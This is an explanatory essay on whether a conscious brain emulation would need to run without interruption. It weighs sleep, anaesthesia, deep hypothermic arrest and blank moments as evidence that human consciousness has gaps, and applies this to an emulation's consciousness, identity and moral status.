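# Must a conscious brain emulation run continuously? Intermittent consciousness, personal identity and moral status

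## What is the question, and where does it come from?

A whole brain emulation is a proposed software copy of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Most of the argument about emulations concerns whether they would have experiences at all. A narrower question is whether gaps in experience would count against an emulation's being conscious, being the same person afterwards, or mattering morally. People do not seem to have experiences around the clock, since they sleep and occasionally undergo general anaesthesia. An accurate emulation would sleep too, and its operators could also stop it, store it, and start it again a year later.

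The question comes from the comments on Chris Hallquist's (2013) *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, a post on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. A commenter called somervta turned the title question into a poll, which asked among other things for the probability that an emulation would be conscious. Another commenter, Armok_GoB, objected that the answers would mean nothing without a matching figure for a biological human, and somervta added a question asking for one. A third, mfb, proposed two conditions for answering the question about emulations, that "the majority of humans falls under the definition of conscious" and that "we don't require 24/7 consciousness from the brain emulation".

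The majority condition excludes definitions of "conscious" so strict that humans could fail to meet them. People in the thread disagreed about what the word meant, and under such a strict definition we would learn little about emulations from finding that one didn't qualify. mfb leaves the choice among the other definitions open. The no-24/7 condition allows an emulation to have periods without experience and still count as conscious. Without it, a respondent could count sleep as evidence against an emulation's consciousness. mfb proposed both conditions in a single sentence beginning with "I guess" and did not argue for either.

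### What an emulation is

The usual definition of brain emulation goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom describe scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. They use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal chain of causes leading to those results, at some chosen level of detail.

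They also give a mathematical version. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the original system at time *t*, *I* its input and *O* its output. A rule *f* takes the system from one state to the next, and a rule *g* reads the output off the state:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

A second system, with its own state *X* and rule *F*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, stays close to the original and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains do not quite fit this definition because they are probably chaotic, so a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's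 own noise. The emulation would then do something that the original might equally well have done.

The distinction matters because a system can imitate a person well without being an emulation of them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which adopts the 2008 definition, gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

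*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes an emulation as a model made up of state variables, fixed parameters and rules for how the state changes. The software applies the rules repeatedly, each time moving the model forward by a short step of simulated time. Since the rules need only the present state and the present input, the operators can save the values of the state variables, halt the machine, and later load the values and continue from the same point. The stored values are the emulation's saved state, and an emulation halted in this way is a paused emulation.

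All this remains hypothetical for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues report whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduce known circuit activity, and simulations that approach the size of a human brain only by simplifying the biophysics. No method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, spike by spike. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon Systems says it has connected an emulated fly brain of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, and its long-term goal is to emulate a human brain. The company had released the code for its brain model, which is based on a 2024 paper, but not the part that connects the brain to the body. Enthusiasts have since connected a newer map of the fly's nervous system to video games and robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of these demonstrations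 whose source he could locate do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious.

### Whether an emulation could be conscious at all

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or having experience. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting an anchovy (an example from the LessWrong thread). Intelligence and the ability to talk about oneself are different things. Several commenters doubted that the word was useful. One of them, itaibn0, thought people used it in so many conflicting ways that he replaced Hallquist's question with one about how we should value emulations morally.

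Hallquist took his account of the main positions from the philosopher David Chalmers. Biological theorists hold that consciousness inherently belongs to living things, so no computer could have it. Functionalists hold that what matters is causal organisation, meaning which internal states cause which others, and that the underlying material is irrelevant. An emulation copies the brain's causal organisation but not its biology, so functionalists expect it to be conscious and biological theorists do not. Hallquist leaned towards functionalism because "biological" seemed to him too fuzzy a category to determine what can be conscious. He worried less about the biological view than about another possibility that nobody had thought of.

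The thread contains a version of the best-known argument for functionalism. Imagine that whenever one of a person's brain cells dies, a device replaces it and interacts with the neighbouring cells exactly as the old cell did. Eventually the whole brain consists of devices, and the person behaves as before. Anyone who thinks that consciousness has gone by then has to explain when it went and why. Hallquist was not fully persuaded. He replied that brain damage can do strange things to a person's awareness, and that piecemeal replacement might slowly remove consciousness without the person realising it. Another commenter objected to the whole idea of emulated consciousness, because even a perfect emulation of fire is not hot. That comparison does not settle the matter, since a simulated calculator really does add, and the two camps disagree about whether consciousness is more like heat or more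 like addition.

Whether an emulation can be conscious is still disputed. The question about interruptions arises only if it can, so we assume for the sake of argument that a running emulation can be conscious.

### Running and being conscious

An emulation is not necessarily conscious whenever it runs. Sandberg and Bostrom set out several levels of success for emulation, and one of the middle levels requires the model to produce a substantial range of the activity typical of the species. Their examples are an awake state and slow-wave sleep, the deep sleep in which large, slow waves of electrical activity pass over the cortex. A computer could therefore be running the emulation perfectly while the emulated brain was asleep. If the sleep was dreamless, there would be no experience while it lasted.

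An emulation can therefore be running and awake, running but in dreamless sleep, or stopped. It has experiences when awake and none in dreamless sleep. It presumably has none when stopped either, at least on the functionalist view, because the states in a stored file don't cause other states. An emulation that runs continuously may still be unconscious some of the time. mfb's phrase about "24/7 consciousness" covers interruptions by both sleep and switching off, and mfb did not say which the condition was meant to address.

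The two kinds of gap also differ in whether they take up simulated time. Sleep does, because it is something the emulated brain does. An eight-hour night lasts eight hours by the emulation's own clock, although a machine running at half speed would need sixteen hours to simulate it. A pause takes up no simulated time. The states before and after it are consecutive, even if a year has passed in the room where the computer stands. If an emulation never slept and ran at normal speed, but its operators switched it off for eight hours out of every twenty-four, it could be conscious for every minute of its own time and for only two thirds of everyone else's. It could then meet a requirement for round-the-clock consciousness by its own clock, but not by an outside clock.

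### Three things a gap might threaten

Linssen and Koene assume that emulation is feasible and set the philosophical debates aside. In a single passage, they write that a running emulation would experience sensations, that the scanned person's identity would carry over to it, and that it might have a claim to human rights. These are separate claims, and a gap in consciousness could be a problem for one but not the others.

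The claim about sensations is about whether the emulation is a conscious being, meaning the kind of thing that has experiences, even if it is not having one now. We ordinarily count a person in dreamless sleep as a conscious being, perhaps because they keep the capacity for consciousness.

Personal identity, as distinct from consciousness, is whatever makes a person at one time the same individual as someone at another time, and not merely someone exactly alike. The commenter ikrase worried more about identity than about consciousness. If uploading killed him but left behind what he called an immortal child of his mind, he would think that far better than dying outright, but not as good as "continuous consciousness". In his eyes, an emulation could be fully conscious and still be somebody else. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise put "mind emulation", which produces experiences, and "personal identity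 emulation", which continues the original person, at separate places on their ladder. They say it is not obvious how their criteria are related, and they do not examine either of these two.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Many people would tie moral status closely to consciousness, but itaibn0 gave no weight to the objection that an emulation might not be conscious. If it behaved like a human, he would give it the same respect as a human, with some reservations about copies and voting rights.

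The answers to these questions can differ, as an example shows. Linssen and Koene point out that a scan which misses synapses could erase or distort a person's memories. Suppose a fault in storage does something similar. Operators stop an emulation of a woman called Anna on Friday and restart it on Monday, but over the weekend the fault scrambles the values that carried her memories and character. Whoever wakes on Monday can feel warm or cold and can be hurt, so she is conscious and very probably has moral status. It is much less clear whether she is Anna, and anyone who thinks that memory and character make a person who she is will say that Anna did not come back. The example also leaves open whether the operators would have wronged someone by deleting the file on Saturday, before the fault, when the emulation was not running and nobody was feeling anything.

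## Are humans conscious around the clock?

The no-24/7 condition is based on the assumption that human consciousness has gaps. If our experience in fact continued through every night and every operation, an emulation with gaps would differ from us, and someone might hold that difference against it. Most people assume that dreamless sleep is a gap, as does the philosopher John Searle. The 2019 review *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* includes his definition of consciousness as the states of awareness that begin when we wake from a dreamless sleep and last until we go to sleep again, fall into a coma or die.

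Researchers can't easily tell whether sleepers ever lack experience. They can't observe another person's experience, so they ask about it after the person wakes. Someone who had no experience will say they remember nothing, but so will someone who had an experience and forgot it.

### Waking sleepers and asking them

Sleep researchers tell the stages of sleep apart mainly with the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the waves are fast and small, similar to those of a waking person. The other stages, called non-REM sleep, are N1 (the drift into sleep), N2 (light sleep) and N3 (slow-wave sleep).

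In the 1950s it looked as if people dreamed almost only in REM sleep. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) describes a large study from that time that obtained dream reports from 80 percent of awakenings in REM sleep but only 7 percent in non-REM sleep. The psychologist David Foulkes later replaced the question "What were you dreaming?" with "What was going through your mind?" and got reports of some experience from up to 70 percent of awakenings. Foulkes thought the earlier question had led people to leave out thoughts and other experiences that were not very visual. Much of the apparent nightly gap in consciousness may have come from the wording of the question.

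Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, asked a question like Foulkes's, but far more often. Seven healthy volunteers practised with the study's questionnaire at home for two weeks and spent a total of 44 nights in the laboratory. A computerised sound alerted them every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever their stage of sleep, and they answered questions over an intercom about 18 times a night. The first question was always what had last been going through their minds before the alarm. They could describe an experience, say they had been experiencing something but couldn't remember what, or say there had been nothing. Because the researchers asked only about the last experience before the alarm, little time passed between the experience and the report.

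The volunteers could describe an experience after 82 percent of awakenings from REM sleep, 77 percent from N1, 42 percent from N2 and 23 percent from N3. These are averages, and individuals varied widely, from 0 to 48 percent for N3. The volunteers were questioned 741 times in all, including a few times when they were awake. They described an experience 45 percent of the time and reported none 22 percent of the time. In the remaining third, they were sure that they had been experiencing something but could not say what.

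Dream researchers call such reports "white dreams", and whether they count as conscious experience affects how often sleepers appear to be unconscious. Darracq and colleagues (2018), in *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, write that sleepers report unconsciousness after 58 percent of awakenings from N2 and 77 percent from N3. Subtracting Siclari and colleagues' percentages for reports with describable content from 100 gives exactly these figures. They therefore seem to include white dreams, although the people who reported them said that they had been experiencing something.

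Newer work draws on many more sleepers. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, pooled 20 sets of data from different laboratories, with 505 participants and 2,643 awakenings. For 1,550 of these they could match the stage of sleep to one of the three kinds of report:

| Stage before waking | Experience with content | Experience, content forgotten | No experience | Awakenings |
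|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 88% | 1% | 11% | 110 |
| N2 | 56% | 8% | 36% | 861 |
| N3 | 48% | 11% | 41% | 64 |
| REM | 81% | 2% | 17% | 515 |

People described an experience after about half of the awakenings from N3, twice the share among Siclari's seven volunteers. That figure comes from only 64 awakenings, so it could easily be inaccurate. But Stucky, who averaged the results of 69 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a similar share for N3, 51 percent, compared with 53 percent for N2 and 83 percent for REM. The average share of awakenings with no experience to report was 36 percent for N2 and 21 percent for N3, though only 22 of the studies reported this. Stucky found no reliable difference between N2 and N3. This fits poorly with the common view that slow waves switch consciousness off, because N3 has the most slow waves and so should clearly have the least experience.

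Sleepers in every stage often report having experienced nothing, most often in N2 and N3. In those two stages, Siclari's volunteers tended to report no experience earlier in the night and to describe experiences later. If an ordinary night contains a gap in consciousness, it is most likely to fall in the non-REM sleep of the first few hours.

### No experience, or no memory of one?

These percentages don't establish how often sleepers have experiences, because sleepers may forget some of them. Let *p* be the fraction of awakenings that interrupt an experience, and *r* the probability that a sleeper who was having an experience wakes with at least an impression of it. If nobody reports experiences that never happened, the share of awakenings followed by a report of experience is *p* × *r*. For N3, the pooled data put this share at 0.59. Sleepers in N3 could therefore be having experiences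 59 percent of the time and remembering them perfectly (*r* = 1), or having experiences all the time with *r* = 0.59. More awakenings would give a more exact value for the product but would not separate *p* from *r*. Wong and colleagues say that a report of no experience may mean either that the sleeper was unconscious or that she failed to recall anything.

Some sleepers who report no experience on waking have almost certainly forgotten one. Stucky compared studies that woke people by calling their names with studies that used an alarm or another sound. People woken by name recalled an experience about 10 percentage points more often overall, and about 20 points more often from non-REM sleep. How people are woken cannot change what they experienced beforehand, so Stucky concludes that many sleepers who report nothing have forgotten a dream. Laboratories that call people by name may differ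 in other ways from those that use an alarm, but the result fits the same review's findings that people recall more when they sleep at home than in a laboratory, and more when they are woken gently.

The reports may also lead us to overestimate *p*. Some early researchers suspected that non-REM dreams arose as people woke up, in which case people would be reporting experiences they did not have while asleep. Foulkes's work weakened a related suspicion, that non-REM dreams were left over from earlier REM sleep, because people also recalled dreams when no REM sleep had come before.

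Wong and colleagues trained a computer program to predict, from the last 30 seconds of EEG before waking, whether a sleeper would report an experience or none. Its score was how often it would rank a randomly chosen recording from before a report of experience above one from before a report of none, so guessing would score 0.5. The program's best average was 0.70 for REM sleep and 0.59 for non-REM sleep. Brain activity therefore differs somewhat before the two kinds of report, but the difference is small in non-REM sleep, where it would be most useful. The scores also don't show whether, before a report of none, the brain was producing less experience or was less able to store it. Stucky describes another experiment, in which one team collected the recordings and a separate team tried to pick out the dreams but did no better than chance.

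Jennifer Windt, Tore Nielsen and Evan Thompson argued in *Does consciousness disappear in dreamless sleep?* (2016) that it is too simple to say that it does, because sleepers may have experiences that are not dreams. They count an experience as a dream only if it places the sleeper in a scene. Sleepers may also have isolated thoughts or images without a scene, and perhaps even simpler experiences. Unless we define dreamless sleep as unconscious, they said, there are good reasons to think that such experiences can occur in every stage of sleep.

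The simplest experiences in sleep most strongly challenge the idea that consciousness stops every night. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* (2026) mentions a mere sense of being present, or of time passing. A sleeper who had only that might truthfully answer "nothing" when asked what had been going through her mind. The idea of such minimal experience is old. According to *Nothingness Is All There Is* (2022), the Advaita Vedānta and Yoga schools of Indian philosophy distinguish dreaming from *sushupti*, a state of sleep without any perception or thought, but hold that there is still something it is like to be in it. They also hold that a person can know of the state only on entering or leaving it, so they rely on memory, as sleep researchers do.

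The idea has a little experimental support. In the 2026 experiment, people judged that they had been sleeping more deeply when they reported an experience than when they reported none. We might have expected the opposite if those who reported none had been the most deeply unconscious. The investigators suggest that some of them had been conscious without any content they could report. But a person who has had no experience for a while cannot feel how deep the sleep was either, and presumably guesses from how they feel on waking. The finding shows at most that reports of no experience don't all come from the same state. It gives no reason to think that everyone who reports no experience actually had one, and Windt and her colleagues' argument doesn't require that.

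### What the isolated forearm test found

General anaesthesia seems more likely to interrupt consciousness, because patients are hard to rouse and usually remember nothing afterwards. But unresponsiveness, unconsciousness and amnesia are different. An unresponsive patient does not react to commands, an unconscious patient has no experience, and an amnesic patient cannot remember the period later. A paralysed patient can be fully conscious but unresponsive, and if the drugs also prevent her from forming memories, she will remember none of it.

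Behaviour can also mislead us in the other direction. In *non-REM parasomnias*, such as sleepwalking, people partly wake from deep sleep and act while still confused. In *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* (2024), patients reported some experience after 81 percent of such episodes and could clearly recall its content after 56 percent. After the other 19 percent they reported no experience, although some had opened their eyes and looked around.

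Anaesthetists can test for consciousness during an operation, without relying on the patient's memory. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses the muscles, so they couldn't signal even if they were awake. In the isolated forearm test, which Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm, like the one used to measure blood pressure, before injecting the paralysing drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the patient can still move that hand. The anaesthetist then asks her to squeeze it.

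Some patients under general anaesthesia squeeze a hand when asked. The review *General Anesthesia* gives a rate of about 5 percent immediately after the breathing tube is inserted, with a higher rate among younger patients, and the researchers who obtained the figure thought it conservative. The review also says that people rarely remember being conscious under anaesthesia, whether they were aware of the operating theatre or only dreaming. A patient who responds and later remembers nothing very likely had an experience and forgot it, which is much better evidence of forgetting than anything from the sleep laboratory.

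Some doubt remains, because squeezing a hand on command might not require much consciousness. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) points out that patients in these tests do not move the free hand of their own accord, though one might expect somebody who woke during an operation to try to alert the staff. Anaesthetists also cannot rely on the usual brain monitor to find such patients. *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia* (2021) describes patients who squeezed a hand while the EEG from the forehead showed the pattern of an adequate anaesthetic. Forehead electrodes cover only the front of the brain.

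The other 95 percent are no easier to classify. The test detects only patients who can hear the request, understand it and act on it, so somebody absorbed in a dream would fail it. To find out about dreams, researchers have given anaesthetic drugs to volunteers outside surgery and questioned them on waking. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (2023) compared interviews with the same healthy men after drug-induced unresponsiveness and after sleep, so that differences between good and bad dream recallers would not distort the results. Earlier work had shown that experiences under these drugs resemble those of early-night non-REM sleep. They tend to be short and pleasant, and they rarely develop into a story. Patients who report dreams after an operation also tend to remember many dreams at home, which again suggests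 that who reports an experience depends a good deal on memory.

Many anaesthetised patients may well have no experience for most of an operation, but neither their stillness nor the absence of later reports establishes this.

### Cooling the brain until its recording goes flat

Surgeons repairing the large artery above the heart sometimes have to stop the patient's circulation completely. At normal body temperature, this would damage the brain within minutes, so they first cool the patient, often to 20 °C or below, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. After the repair, they restart the circulation and rewarm the patient. Doctors call this procedure *deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* puts the safe duration at about 20 to 30 minutes.

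As the brain cools, its electrical activity fades until the EEG goes flat. One current study protocol, *Surgery on the aortic arch and feasibility of electroencephalography (SAFE) monitoring*, defines electrical silence in newborns as activity below 2 microvolts for three minutes. The temperature at which the EEG goes flat varies widely between patients. At 20 °C, between 75 and 88 percent of patients still have some activity, and in one study more than 95 percent had a flat EEG only after cooling to 12.7 °C. Some surgical teams wait for a flat EEG before they stop the circulation, since this may protect the brain. According to *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass*, the activity returns once blood is flowing and the brain warms.

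After such a stop, some patients suffer strokes or confusion, and in adults the risk is greater if the brain has to get warmer before its continuous activity resumes. But most seem to return to ordinary life. *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* cites a 2018 study by Stewart and colleagues, in which patients had about the same long-term survival and quality of life as people who had undergone coronary surgery without circulatory arrest. Just over three quarters of the circulatory arrest patients had been cooled to 20 °C or below. Quality of life is not a test of memory or character, but patients who had lost their memories along with their brain activity would hardly have done so well. Whatever stores a person's memories therefore seems able to survive an interruption of the activity that an EEG records.

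Doctors had generally assumed that patients have no experience during the arrest. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) made a first attempt to check this in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*. They enrolled 36 patients and placed a strip of electrodes across each patient's forehead. During the arrest, a tablet showed pictures while headphones played the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes. None of the 35 patients interviewed afterwards remembered the pictures or the words. When asked to name the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients chose the right ones. Ross and colleagues concede that this may be chance, because the fruits are so common.

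Three patients had other memories, including a conversation with God and some annoying Australian voices. These memories may date from the arrest itself or from the hours before and after it, and EEG can't be used to tell which because none of the three patients had a usable recording. Of the nine patients who did, six had flat recordings during the arrest and three showed slow delta waves, which Ross and colleagues treat as a possible sign of consciousness. That interpretation is generous, because delta waves are also characteristic of slow-wave sleep. Oddly, the waves also appeared only while the brain was getting no blood, since these three recordings were flat in the minutes before circulation stopped and flat again after it resumed. The waves seem at least as likely to be a disturbance in the recording as a return of consciousness.

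A flat recording does not show that all brain activity has stopped. Scalp electrodes register the combined activity of very large numbers of cells near the brain's surface, so small groups of cells or structures deep inside could remain active without leaving a visible trace. Ross's forehead strip covered less than a full set of electrodes would. Even when a brain is electrically silent, chemical reactions in its cells continue at a slower rate, whereas a paused emulation has stopped completely.

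Even so, this is the closest that living people come to being paused. In one respect it is also better evidence for gaps in consciousness than sleep or ordinary anaesthesia, because the case does not depend on the patient's failure to remember anything. The recording gives an independent reason to think that the brain was not doing what it does when people have experiences. Anyone who maintains that the patient was conscious throughout has to suppose that experience can continue on activity too faint, too scattered or too deep for the electrodes to register.

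### Blank moments while awake

People may also have gaps in consciousness while awake. In *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025) studied moments when awake people report that their minds were empty. Sixty-two volunteers watched a series of digits or faces and pressed a button for each one except an occasional target. Every 40 to 70 seconds, the researchers interrupted them and asked where their attention had just been. On average, volunteers said they had been on task at 52 percent of the interruptions, thinking about something else at 35 percent, and thinking about nothing at 16 percent. The last figure includes "don't remember" answers, which made up 2.6 percent of all replies.

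The volunteers' behaviour and brain activity fitted what they said. In the five seconds before they reported a blank, they responded more slowly and missed more stimuli than at other times. The researchers could tell from the EEG whether a volunteer had just seen a face or a digit when the volunteer was attending to the task, but not before a blank. A late brain response that some scientists associate with becoming conscious of a stimulus was also missing before a blank, and distant areas of the cortex seemed to share less information.

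Munoz-Musat and colleagues favour the view that blanks are real gaps in the content of consciousness, and they mention theories on which experience comes in separate episodes anyway. But they allow that a person might report a blank because she failed to notice or store her experience, or had no words for it. The volunteers also still responded to more than 80 percent of the stimuli during these periods. It would be surprising if they had no experience while doing so, although people can do many things without attending to them.

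How often researchers find blanks also depends on how they look for them. In experiments reported in *Mind-blanking* (Ward and Wegner, 2013), people who had to catch their own blanks reported about three each, while people interrupted at intervals reported fewer than one. Ward and Wegner suspect that interruptions miss many blanks. But people who catch their own minds being blank have noticed something, and it is not obvious that they could do that without having any experience.

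A more drastic example is the absence seizure, in which a person with epilepsy briefly stops and stares, apparently awake but out of touch with their surroundings. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* treats these seizures as brief periods of wakefulness without consciousness, but warns that some patients may retain a minimal form of experience.

### How secure is the claim that people have gaps?

Human consciousness very probably has gaps, though no experiment has proved it. A person's consciousness has a gap if she has been without experience for even one stretch of time between two periods of experience. Anyone who denies that people have gaps must hold that experience continues through every minute of every night and every anaesthetic, and through circulatory arrest with a flat EEG. Some people who report having experienced nothing may have forgotten their experiences, and others may have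 had simple experiences without reportable content, but nobody has shown that these two explanations account for all such reports.

Deep cooling is the best evidence that human consciousness has gaps, but few people undergo it. Sleep would make gaps a normal part of human life, but the evidence that it causes them is weaker. Most people probably spend some part of the night without experience, most likely in non-REM sleep during the first few hours. We don't know how long that part lasts, and the sleep laboratory's figures for awakenings without a report give only a rough upper limit.

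## Must a conscious being be conscious at every moment?

Most of us would say that people are conscious beings even though their consciousness has gaps. This is consistent because "conscious" has two meanings. A woman in dreamless sleep is not conscious at that moment, but she is still a conscious being. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, includes both meanings in its definition. Under that definition, calling a person, animal or AI system conscious means either that it is having an experience or that it is capable of having one.

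Philosophers also distinguish conscious states, such as a pain, from conscious creatures, such as the animal that feels it (Rosenthal and Weisberg, *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, 2025). Calling a creature conscious can mean that it is able to sense and respond to its world, or that it is awake and alert and exercising that ability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consciousness*, 2004). A sleeping dog has the ability but is not fully exercising it. Being awake is not quite the same as having experience, because dreamers have experiences too, but we can likewise distinguish being able to have experiences from having them.

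A disposition is an ability that something keeps while it is not using it. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Much of what we say about minds is also dispositional. Butlin and colleagues point out that you may remember the address of your childhood home even though the memory usually has no effect on your experience. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, adopts a definition of consciousness by example that counts dreams as conscious and dispositional knowledge as not conscious. A disposition to have experiences is likewise not an experience, so a sleeper can have the disposition all night without being conscious all night.

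"Is the emulation conscious?" can mean either "Is it conscious now?" or "Is it a conscious being?" If an emulation of Anna is running but in dreamless sleep, it is not conscious now, but it may be a conscious being. A respondent to the LessWrong poll who took the question to be about the present would have needed to know which moment in the emulation's existence was meant. The poll makes more sense if it is about whether an emulation would be a conscious being, and mfb's no-24/7 condition in effect selects that meaning.

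### The parity argument

A short argument supports mfb's condition. It is a parity argument, meaning that it asks for equal treatment of two cases:

1. Humans have gaps in their consciousness.
2. Humans are conscious beings.
3. An emulation should not have to meet a stricter standard of timing than humans do, unless a relevant difference between them justifies it.
4. So, unless there is such a difference, gaps alone do not stop an emulation from being a conscious being.

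The first two premises alone refute the claim that every conscious being is conscious at all times. Someone could still hold that machines must be conscious at all times although people need not be, but under the third premise they would need a reason for treating the two differently.

One counterexample refutes a general claim, so the first premise can be quite weak. It would be enough if one surgical patient had no experience while her brain was cold and her EEG was flat, even if not everybody has a gap in consciousness every night.

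Some philosophers would question even that much certainty about sleep. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the information that a system unifies, implies that there is little or no consciousness in deep sleep, when brain areas stop communicating effectively. *Why have neuroscientists thought that consciousness disappears during dreamless sleep?* argues that the theory is seriously limited as an account of experience and cannot rule out consciousness in dreamless sleep.

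If human experience never stopped, the parity argument would lose its example, but it would not follow that a conscious being must be conscious continuously. Every human being has also had a liver, but that alone does not show that a conscious being needs one. An accurate emulation would also reproduce the activity of the sleeping brain. If people have some faint experience during that activity, functionalists would expect the emulation to have it too. The emulation's experience would then have gaps only when the emulation was stopped.

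Hardly anyone denies the second premise, though people may disagree about whether it holds during the gap. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) defines a being as phenomenally conscious if and only if it has phenomenally conscious states. If this means having them now, a woman in dreamless sleep stops being a conscious being until she wakes or dreams. That sounds odd, but it doesn't weaken the argument, because we can describe a sleeping emulation in the same way. To reject parity, an opponent needs a standard that the sleeping woman meets and the emulation does not.

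*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) offers such a standard. It defends biological idealism, the view that consciousness is the basic stuff of reality and that only a living, self-maintaining body can form a separate conscious subject, which rules out machines. On this view, a living body remains a subject even in dreamless sleep, so the sleeping woman still counts as one. Few philosophers hold this view. Even if it is true, running the emulation without interruption would not make it a conscious subject.

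### Does it matter that a sleeping brain stays active?

An emulation's sleep copies ours, so it is hard to find any difference in timing between a sleeping emulation and a sleeping person. At least one theory of machine consciousness also includes sleep. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) describes a theoretical machine, the CTM, in which processors compete to get pieces of information into a small short-term memory. A Sleep processor, which the paper describes as an on/off switch for consciousness, can keep the others out by submitting a piece with a very high value. The machine is then unconscious, although its processors can still carry out tasks and communicate with one another. If the value falls somewhat, dreams can enter the memory, and if it falls further, the machine wakes.

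Pauses are more likely to involve a relevant difference, because a person's brain remains busy in dreamless sleep, whereas a stopped emulation does nothing. Shanahan (2025) draws a similar contrast between brains and language models in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. A language model produces its answer one small piece of text at a time, and its operators can suspend it between pieces for as long as they like without changing the answer. Nobody can do this in practice to an animal's brain. Shanahan describes the brain of a person asleep in bed as "a maelstrom of ongoing electrical activity". He adds that if a cook's brain could stop in the middle of a task, the pan would boil over. But the pan would also boil over if the cook fell asleep, and that wouldn't make us doubt that he is a conscious being.

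Anyone who thinks the brain's activity makes a relevant difference has to explain why it matters when it produces no experience. The obvious explanation is that it keeps the brain in working order. Brain cells need a steady supply of energy to stay alive, and a brain that stopped working altogether would soon be unable to start again. An emulation's saved state needs very little upkeep. So the activity may be essential to a brain, but only because brains decay, and an emulation that does without it has not obviously lost anything that bears on consciousness.

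Deep cooling suggests the same answer. Patients cooled for surgery can lose nearly all the electrical activity that an EEG records and still be conscious beings when they recover. A critic can fairly reply that the cooled brain has not stopped as completely as a paused emulation. But this reply relies on the slow chemistry that continues in the cooled brain, rather than on the ceaseless electrical activity of the sleeping brain, and it is unclear why that chemistry should make somebody a conscious being. Suppose surgeons could also stop the chemistry, which nobody can do, and later revive the patient with her memories intact. If she woke up and began talking, it would be strange to conclude that she was not a conscious being because her brain had stopped for an hour.

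Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument for a deeper difference between computers and living things. In a computation, only the order of the steps matters, so a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation. For a living system, time is physical and continuous. If consciousness depends on this kind of time, an emulation may never be conscious. But the problem would be that operators could interrupt the emulation, which is true even of one that runs for a century without a pause. Seth's argument therefore gives no reason to favor emulations that run continuously over those that pause.

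The parity argument is strongest for gaps that resemble human ones. Operators may cause an emulation's pauses from outside, but anaesthetists also cause gaps in human consciousness. The length of a pause is also hard to use against the emulation, since no time passes by its own clock. The argument is weaker if the operators halt the emulation after every step of its calculation, because no known human gap resembles this.

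### What has to be supplied before experience occurs?

The argument so far supports the claim that an emulation with gaps can be a conscious being while it runs. Whether it remains one while stopped depends on whether it still has the capacity for consciousness.

Duncan (2019) gives the most explicit definition of that capacity in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, as part of a theory of survival. A person has the capacity at a given time if their parts, and the relations among them, are then such that the person is conscious or would be if appropriately stimulated. Duncan counts stimulation as appropriate if it does not add or remove parts directly responsible for consciousness, or rearrange them beyond the small changes that any stimulation causes. Alarm clocks, cold water and cardiopulmonary resuscitation therefore qualify, but a frontal lobe transplant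 does not if that lobe is one of those parts.

Duncan does not discuss emulations, but his definition can be applied to them if we assume that a running emulation can be conscious. The following cases begin with those that need the least before experience can occur:

| Case | What must be supplied | Capacity by Duncan's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Light sleeper | A noise or a touch | Yes |
| Anaesthetised patient | Time for the drug to wear off | Yes |
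| Cooled patient | Warmth and circulating blood | Probably |
| Paused emulation on its own machine | A command to resume | Probably |
| Saved state on a shelf | A suitable computer, the emulation software, power, and someone to load the file | No |
| Saved state that has never been run | The same | No |

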